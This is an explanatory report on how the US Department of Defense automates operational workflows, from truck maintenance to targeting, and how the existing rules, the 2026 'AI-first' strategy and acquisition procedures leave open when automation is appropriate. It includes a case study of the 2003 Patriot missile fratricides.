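# Automating Operational Workflows in the US Department of Defense Without Clear Standards for When Automation Is Appropriate

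## What operational workflows are and what it means to automate one

An operational workflow is a repeated sequence of steps that a military organization follows to complete a task, such as filing a travel claim or approving an air strike. Automating a workflow means giving some of its steps to a machine. *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out, which fits military work well enough.

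The Department of Defense (DoD) runs the US armed forces and the civilian agencies that supply them. President Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title in the White House's *Executive Order 14347* (2025), but the statutes keep the older name. According to Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, neither defense bill before Congress in December 2026 would change the statutory name.

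The DoD already uses artificial intelligence (AI) in logistics, intelligence analysis, maintenance, planning and personnel management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related investments. The DoD has no common test for which steps to automate or how reliable the software must be first. It also has not settled what the operator, the person who uses an automated process and answers for its result, must understand about that process.

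### A broken truck, from report to repair

Suppose an Army truck develops a brake leak. The U.S. Army's *Hip-Pocket Guide*, a summary of maintenance procedure, sets out most of what happens next. The crew finds the leak during routine checks and writes it on an inspection worksheet. If the crew can fix it on the spot, they fix it and note the correction. Otherwise the worksheet goes to the maintenance supervisor, who confirms that the work is necessary and assigns a mechanic. The mechanic confirms the fault and, if the part is on hand, installs it. If not, a clerk enters the fault in the Army's logistics database and orders the part, and the shop schedules the repair for when the part arrives. The supervisor then inspects the finished work, the clerk updates the worksheet, and the database generates the form that releases the truck for use.

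Four people work on this job, and three of the steps are checks on a fault or a repair. Anyone who automates the workflow has to decide what happens to those checks.

Paper forms cause much of the delay. *Digital PMCS* (Parker and Cleversley, 2021) describes daily supply convoys carrying maintenance worksheets between crews and mechanics, while the official record of which vehicles worked lagged behind what soldiers were telling each other. At Fort Irwin, California, a team tried sending the worksheet over a wireless network, using shared folders for the crew, the mechanic and the motor sergeant. In the proposed design, a mechanic's digital signature closes the file to the crew and opens it to the next approver. This saves a good deal of driving, and the same people still make each judgment about the truck. The trial showed that the network could carry the files across miles of desert, but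 Parker and Cleversley gave no figures for how much sooner parts arrived.

A newer Army tool handles more of the maintenance job. Soldiers in a 2026 pilot can query a program called AIAM for repair references, use it to document faults for supervisors to vet, and look up parts inventory, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*. Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, said in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) that the aim was to take "cognitive and administrative burden" off soldiers. The Fort Irwin team reduced the administrative burden, but reducing the cognitive burden is a bigger step because finding the right procedure is already part of working out what is wrong.

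### Bots, predictive models and agents

People call nearly all such software "AI", which is too broad a term. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI by purpose (decision support, weapons, support to operations, bureaucracy) and argue that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. For people who have to test or supervise the software, how it works matters as much as its purpose. Three kinds of automation are worth distinguishing.

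Robotic process automation uses scripted bots, which follow fixed rules that a person wrote. A bot might copy the part number from the truck's worksheet into an order form. Testers can compare its behavior with the rules, and its failures are mundane. If someone redesigns the form, the bot may stop, or it may put the number in the wrong box on every order until somebody notices. Ng, Chen and colleagues (2021) described robotic process automation as well established, and expected software to make more and more of the cognitive decisions in business processes.

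A predictive model uses patterns in past data to calculate a score, such as the chance that a truck's transmission will fail within a month or that a shape in a photograph is a tank. It will sometimes be wrong even when it works as its builders intended. Testing therefore means measuring its error rates on data similar to what it will process in use, and somebody has to choose the score at which it flags a case.

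An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose and carry out several steps toward a goal. An agent told to have the truck ready by Friday might search the manual, query three depots, place an order and write to the supervisor. Given the same goal a week later, it might take different steps, so testers cannot list every possible sequence in advance. An early mistake, such as using the wrong model year, can also affect every later step even though each of those steps looks reasonable.

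The chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes the military's supplies, said the agency already had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). That label combines two of the kinds of automation and gives little idea of how much those programs decide.

### Four functions, each with its own setting

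A useful description of automation states both the kind of software and which part of the job it takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

For the truck, a sensor could report brake pressure continuously, making data gathering almost fully automatic. A model could suggest the likely fault, but the mechanic would still remove the wheel to check, so the analysis would be only partly automated. The supervisor could decide alone whether to repair the truck now or restrict its use for a week. Once the supervisor signs, a bot could order the part, but a person would still install it. Because the degree of automation can vary between steps,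 "Has the Army automated truck maintenance?" is too coarse a question to answer.

The same division applies to weapons. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. The system's information gathering, analysis and choice of action are all highly automated, but a human controls the execution.

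Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend automating the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level if necessary, but automating the choice of action only to a moderate level "unless 100 percent reliability can be assured." Their main evidence is a 2007 simulation by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. In one condition, the software showed only data about the possible pairings, such as distances. In the others, it recommended pairings by giving a ranked list of them all, the top three, or the single best. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than plain data did, and they sped up decisions. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell drastically in all three conditions that used them, but it did not fall with plain data. The harm was greater when the software was right 80 percent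 of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation is that when bad advice is rare, people become complacent and follow it.

The task was simplified and had a deliberately high error rate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fielded systems. The result is still a problem for decision support, which usually means software that sorts information or recommends an action while a person formally decides. The participants formally decided in every condition, and a ranked list was enough to mislead them. But banning recommendations would give up gains in speed and accuracy that are valuable in combat. Whether recommendations are worth using depends on how often they are wrong and how serious the consequences of a wrong choice are. Parasuraman and colleagues list both among their criteria for automating a function, after the effect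 on human performance.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm sounded, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the people in charge at the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over their sub-postmasters, 736 of whom were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement.

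Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance on automation. People reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, an Army Research Laboratory report, noted that research had often found both errors among operators, and later experimenters have looked for both in officers who read AI advice. Training that only teaches people to distrust automation may therefore replace over-reliance with aversion.

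Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the terms that most of this literature still uses. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and automation bias is one cause of it. Disuse is neglect of automation that could help. Algorithm aversion can cause disuse, and so can experience, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

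That happens easily when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 trucks in a fleet of 1,000 will have a transmission failure this month. A model catches nine of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the 990 healthy trucks. Mechanics then have 108 flags to follow up, 99 of them on trucks with nothing wrong. It would be reasonable for a mechanic to give up on the flags after the first 20. The fault lies with whoever set the threshold without considering how rare the failure was, which Parasuraman and Riley identify as a frequent source of the problem.

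Their remaining term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effects on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. It is also the error most relevant to a department without a common test, since the people who decide what to automate are often not the people who will use the system.

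Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hard ones. The easy tasks had kept the operator in practice. Without them, manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade. Yet by the time a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the job calls for more skill than average. The first generation of operators may hide the problem because, unlike their successors, they learned the work by hand.

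Asking the operator to watch does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. More fundamentally, if an organization installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Some operators respond by refusing the role. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the staff would switch the process to manual.

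Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on simulators. Both remedies cost money. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. That conflicts with any business case based on saving labor.

### Which workflows are candidates

Bainbridge's argument matters more in some jobs than in others. A clerk whose ordering bot has failed can pick up the phone, while an air defense crew may have only seconds to act. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point more cautiously, writing that some administrative and support activities may be easier to automate than combat functions.

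Much of the difference comes from whether someone can check the result independently of the software, whether someone can undo an error before it does harm, and how much time a reviewer has. The scores below are rough judgments about a typical task of each type. A score of "high" means that human review has a good chance of working.

| Workflow | Typical task | Can someone check the result? | Can someone undo an error? | Time for review |
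|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Answering a personnel question | High: the rule or record is there to consult | High, until someone acts on the answer | High: hours to days |
| Accounting | Matching payments to records | High: the figures have to agree | High: a correcting entry usually suffices | High: days to weeks |
| Maintenance and supply | Predicting a failure, ordering a part | Medium: inspection can confirm a fault, but a prevented failure leaves little trace | Medium: a wrong order, yes; a crash after a missed fault, no | Medium: hours to days |
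| Document classification | Deciding whether a record is secret | Medium: the answer rests on expert judgment | Medium: officials can release a withheld record later, but cannot recall a released secret | High per batch, low per page |
| Planning | Comparing courses of action (candidate plans) | Low: nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone | Medium: yes, until forces move | Medium: hours to days, less in combat |
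| Air defense | Identifying and engaging an incoming missile | Low in the time available | Low: no, once an interceptor hits | Low: seconds to minutes |
| Targeting | Nominating a target for a strike | Medium: other intelligence may contradict it | Low: no, after the strike | Varies: minutes to days |

The time column can mislead because a large volume of work leaves little time for each item. A reviewer with a week to read ten thousand documents has only seconds for each. A single row can also cover very different cases. An accounting error is easy to reverse while it is only a ledger entry, but much harder to reverse once somebody acts on it, as the Post Office prosecutions show.

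A low score does not mean that people should do the work by hand, either. Air defense scores low on all three properties, but it is also the job where humans are least able to keep up. Bainbridge held that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. A military under missile attack does not have that last option. When a reviewer has no time to check the system's actions and no way to undo them, assurance has to come from testing and training done before anyone switches the system on.

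## What current rules say about when to automate

A DoD official deciding whether to automate a job can consult a weapons directive, five ethical principles, White House memos, several statutes and many acquisition instructions. Most of these cover how to build, test or buy software once someone has decided to acquire it. The few that address whether to automate mainly concern weapons.

### Weapons that select their own targets

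The most detailed rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, and time the shot.

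Designers of both kinds of weapon system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or list forbidden weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS about the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in DoD policy.

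The directive does require two reviews of an autonomous weapon. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and that there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then, testers must have assessed how the weapon performs and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must also have training that covers its capabilities and limitations.

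The directive comes closer than any other DoD rule to a test for automating a job. It specifies who decides, when, and on which subjects they need evidence, but it sets no passing score. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and leaves minimum thresholds for reliability as future work for the under secretary for research to oversee. There is a reasonable argument for omitting a number, since an interceptor that protects a ship and a drone that hunts vehicles should not have to meet the same one. But the reviewers must then settle on an acceptable level for each weapon, and the directive doesn't require them to publish it.

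The directive exempts much of air defense from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire at materiel, such as missiles, rather than at people. They must still meet the requirements for testing, operator training and an understandable interface. For other autonomous weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Secretary to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

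Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. The DoD may keep its approvals secret, or developers may avoid the review by leaving target selection to a person. The review may also have deterred good proposals. According to Lawfare, its scope and purpose were so unclear under the 2012 directive that some DoD leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. This partly supports the DoD's complaint about its own procedures, but it suggests that the remedy is a clearer rule.

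### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a bot that orders truck parts or an agent that drafts battle plans.

Targeting software is harder to classify. If a program is separate from any weapon and gives its recommendations to a person, its owner can argue that it is not a weapon system. If it is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets, so it needs testing but no senior review. In both cases, the classification depends on who selects the target, regardless of how much of the preceding work the software does.

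Whether a human makes the final choice is a poor guide to risk. In Rovira and colleagues' simulation, bad recommendations misled participants even though they made every final choice themselves. An operator who approves the first item on a machine's list has probably "selected" the target under the directive. But three of the DoD's most senior officials cannot personally examine every program that ranks targets, and an operator with time and independent intelligence is a real safeguard.

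Critics disagree about how much to change the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition in the directive and could bring a good deal of decision support under review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update.

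The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. The update gave the DoD a chance to settle when automation is appropriate, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

### Five principles and a plan to apply them

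For AI outside weapons, the DoD's broadest commitments are the AI Ethical Principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Directive 3000.09 restates all five:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
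- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the DoD tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An official could satisfy all five of the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI and still automate the wrong job. Suppose the Army wants an agent that diagnoses faults in trucks and orders the parts. Under the principles, the Army would define the task, test the agent, keep records, assign responsibility and install an off switch, but it would have no guidance on whether mechanics should keep making the diagnosis themselves.

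The reliability principle comes closest to setting a standard for when to automate, because it implies that officials should not field software unless they can state a well-defined use for it. That requirement is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which appeal to people because they can be used for almost anything. The traceability principle requires operators to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, which could mean an hour's briefing or a month's course.

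In 2022 the DoD published its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* to put the principles into practice. It covers governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the wider AI ecosystem, and the workforce. Most of this work is institutional, such as training staff and building testing tools, and an official could not use the pathway to look up whether a particular workflow should be automated. When the DoD revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it was still assigning officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and the pathway. Auditors have since examined how far the DoD's components carried out the pathway.

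### White House rules for ordinary software

Civilian agencies have something closer to a screening test. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21. According to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the memo requires agencies to identify uses of AI that are "high-impact", for example because they affect privacy or access to benefits. An agency must complete an impact assessment before deploying one, and must follow minimum risk practices. Its chief AI officer may waive particular requirements only based on a written risk assessment for that system, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver where the law allows.

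This procedure is based on the consequences of a use, which someone must consider in advance. It is less clear how much of the DoD's work it covers. In June 2026, the White House described M-25-21 as guidance for systems other than national security systems. Under federal law, national security systems include those used for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, along with any classified system, but generally not routine business applications such as payroll and logistics. An unclassified program for ordering truck parts therefore seems to fall under M-25-21, though few people would call it high-impact. A program that decides a soldier's disability benefits is more likely to count as high-impact. The memo does not cover software that recommends targets.

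The DoD is also exempt from the public inventories in which other agencies list their AI uses, so GAO had to leave it out of that part of its review. Some secrecy is unavoidable in a military, but the exemption makes it hard for outsiders to see which workflows the DoD has automated, including those in its offices.

For national security systems, NSPM-11 ordered a separate governance policy within 90 days, as consistent with the civilian rules as is appropriate. It also repealed National Security Memorandum-25, from 2024, and its related guidance. That Biden administration guidance had included a list of prohibited uses of AI, the closest thing the national security agencies had to a common list of jobs not to automate. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismissed the new memorandum's civil liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,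 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does require testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But it defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone else must decide what to require.

### The nuclear exception and other statutes

Congress set the clearest limit in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

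The provision is unusual in naming both a workflow and the step in it that people must keep, and it applies no matter how reliable the software becomes. But its scope is narrow. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, it reserves only the last, action, for people. It does not directly settle how far software may gather and analyze the warning data that a president would see first, although a persuasive error could do the most harm in those functions. The provision is also a statement of policy, with no penalty attached.

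Other recent legislation concerns the assessment of AI more than its use. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act directs the DoD to form a cross-functional team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Such a framework would let a logistics office and a combat unit compare test results. But it would not settle whether either should automate a task, because a model accurate enough to sort supply requests may be far too unreliable to nominate targets.

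A Senate committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 act in June 2026, with provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The act is still unfinished, so officials cannot yet rely on those provisions.

### The January 2026 strategy: automate faster

The DoD's leaders, meanwhile, have made their own preference plain. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered every component to help turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. The memo set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

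| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Have combat units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
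| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million personnel access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for deploying agents in office workflows |

Each project had six months to show something to its users. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects of its own. The memo gives no criteria for choosing them, so a component with only one good candidate would have to name two others anyway. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

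Two further orders in the memo affect how much checking a system receives. The first requires the DoD to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this ability a primary criterion in future purchases. Under the second, a "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memo's list of possible "blockers" includes contracting, hiring, testing, certification, and the Authorization to Operate, which is the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three reviewers of autonomous weapons before development.

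The existing rules differ in how exposed they are to a waiver:

| Rule | Work it covers | Does it rule out automating anything? | Who can set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons | No, but many autonomous weapons need senior approval | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent need; possibly the board |
| AI Ethical Principles | All DoD AI | No | DoD leaders |
| M-25-21 | Systems outside national security | Not outright, but high-impact uses need an assessment first | A chief AI officer, for specific requirements |
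| Nuclear policy in the fiscal 2025 act | Carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, a person must act | Congress |

Some limits on automation had come from the companies that sell the models. A usage policy that bars a model from fully autonomous weapons, for example, is a crude rule about which jobs to automate. The January memo ordered that DoD contracts allow "any lawful use" instead. When the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the DoD took what Arms Control Today called "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The DoD can fairly argue that a vendor should not decide how the armed forces operate. But without vendor limits, the DoD must rely more on its own, which, outside nuclear weapons, rarely rule out automating a job.

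### Is delay the greater risk?

The memo's central judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. The memo does not define the term or estimate either risk.

Still, there is a good case for the judgment. The work that AI would replace also contains errors, and an adversary that automates sooner may be able to decide and strike sooner. Slow approval can also leave troops with worse software, because AI models improve so quickly that one that takes two years to certify may be less reliable than an uncertified successor. Some faults appear only in use, so the memo calls for constant field experiments, with feedback "within days not years".

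Suppose clerks process 10,000 parts orders a month and get 3 percent wrong, while a new program would get 2 percent wrong. Each month of delay would then cause 100 avoidable errors, and a year-long approval would cause 1,200. But if the program actually gets 5 percent wrong, using it would add 200 errors a month until somebody notices. For parts orders, trying the program and counting its mistakes may well be the quickest way to find its error rate, since most wrong orders are easy to correct. The memo applies the same judgment about delay to both parts orders and strikes, even though testing a program on strikes would mean learning its error rate from the people killed by mistake.

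To measure success, it requires the seven projects to report how quickly they deploy, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the DoD, to measure how much people use AI systems. Usage can rise because a tool is good, because commanders expect people to use it, or because users have stopped checking its output, so measuring it doesn't distinguish what Parasuraman and Riley call use from what they call misuse.

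The memo also calls for measures of "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on impact and usage together. A good measure of impact could answer the objection. For the truck workflow, it might compare how many vehicles were fit for duty before and after, and count how many faults the software missed. But usage is much easier to measure, because a server logs it automatically, while measuring impact requires a baseline and someone to investigate the errors. Program leaders in a hurry will be tempted to rely on usage.

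### Buying the software

The DoD can write rules for a specific kind of work. Its chief information officer approved guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The controls for most other custom software come from the Software Acquisition Pathway, the DoD's standard procedure for buying and building such software in short cycles.

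In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested that procedure on two hypothetical programs. One combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other is a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans. Lugo and Davis took both through the planning phase and assessed whether the rules gave the program office explicit, partial or no usable guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over time and human oversight.

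The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting program, only testing was rated "explicit", and that rating depended on supplementary CDAO guidance that a program office might overlook. The other four concerns were rated "partial". On maintenance, Lugo and Davis found no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorizing a model whose performance declines, and they warned that offices might treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. That risk grows if new models arrive within 30 days of release.

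Human oversight rated "partial" because it is covered in guidance but not in the requirements of the acquisition procedure. The ethical principles and the 2022 pathway contain plenty of guidance on accountability, limits on use and the ability to override a system. But the acquisition procedure requires no document setting out how people will oversee the system, and no review to check that they can. A program manager could therefore reach the development phase without having settled who may overrule the software, or how. The gap does less harm in the flight planner than in the targeting system, because a reviewer can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures, while the targeting operator has to judge a probability and recognize when conditions have moved outside those the model can handle.

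These ratings are the judgments of one analyst with acquisition experience, who assigned them for hypothetical programs using rules collected in November 2025. A capable office could fill the gaps on its own initiative, and some probably do. The finding about oversight is more reliable than the ratings as a whole because anyone can check whether the procedure requires such a document.

Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with required content on oversight and defined triggers for retraining and reauthorization. This would leave program offices less to work out for themselves, but it would not help them decide whether to automate, since the pathway begins only after someone has chosen to acquire the software.

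## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: automatic engagement and untrained crews

Air defense leaves people less time to check a machine than almost any other military job. The US Army fielded Patriot, its main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, in 1984. By the time the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Army's guidance to crews was to let the computer fire by default. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the pilot's F-16.

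### How a battery finds and engages a target

A typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An engagement runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer follows it as a "track".
2. The software classifies the track from its speed, location and flight path. It might label the object an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals.
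3. The battery sends a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. An enemy will not answer, but neither will a friend whose equipment has failed.
4. The crew adds what it knows from outside, such as reports from headquarters, and applies the rules of engagement.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it.
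6. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if the crew acts, but in automatic mode it fires at whatever the software has classified as a threat unless the crew intervenes.

Hawley worked on Army air defense for more than 35 years, much of that time as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

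The Army changed its mind about automatic engagement during the 1991 Gulf War. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds the Patriots hit. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts that one Scud killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran after a timing error in Patriot's software, for which engineers had already written a fix. The Army was still confident in the system after the war, and according to Hawley, it then reduced its crews' experience level and training. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

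### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

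The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that many factors contributed to the accident. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missile types from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

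The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that produced no cockpit warning, although ground staff had tested its encrypted mode before takeoff. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft. Planners had set the Tornado's return route without accounting for the Patriot batteries' positions.

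The board called this crew fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and had not focused on spotting false alarms. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

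In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. That fits Kahn and colleagues' statement that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If this was one of those incidents, the Army already had a human approving the shot, but the approval added little because the crew had almost no information except what the computer gave them.

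### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, causing no casualties. According to Ding, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The machine's mistake misled the pilot, who was outside the battery's crew and could not inspect or override the system.

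After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted to return the final launch decision to a person. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2 the system displayed a false ballistic missile track. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference, which could occur when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in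 Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. He notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short to wait for approval from a higher headquarters, but doesn't say how long this crew had. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

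The standby procedure worked as a safeguard only if the director remembered a setting at another location. In automatic mode, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The Army could have discovered this by testing the new procedure on a false track in an exercise before using it in combat.

### A low error rate in a crowded sky

In both shootdowns the crews thought they were firing at missiles. Patriot was not assigned to attack aircraft in that war, according to the public summary of a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage.

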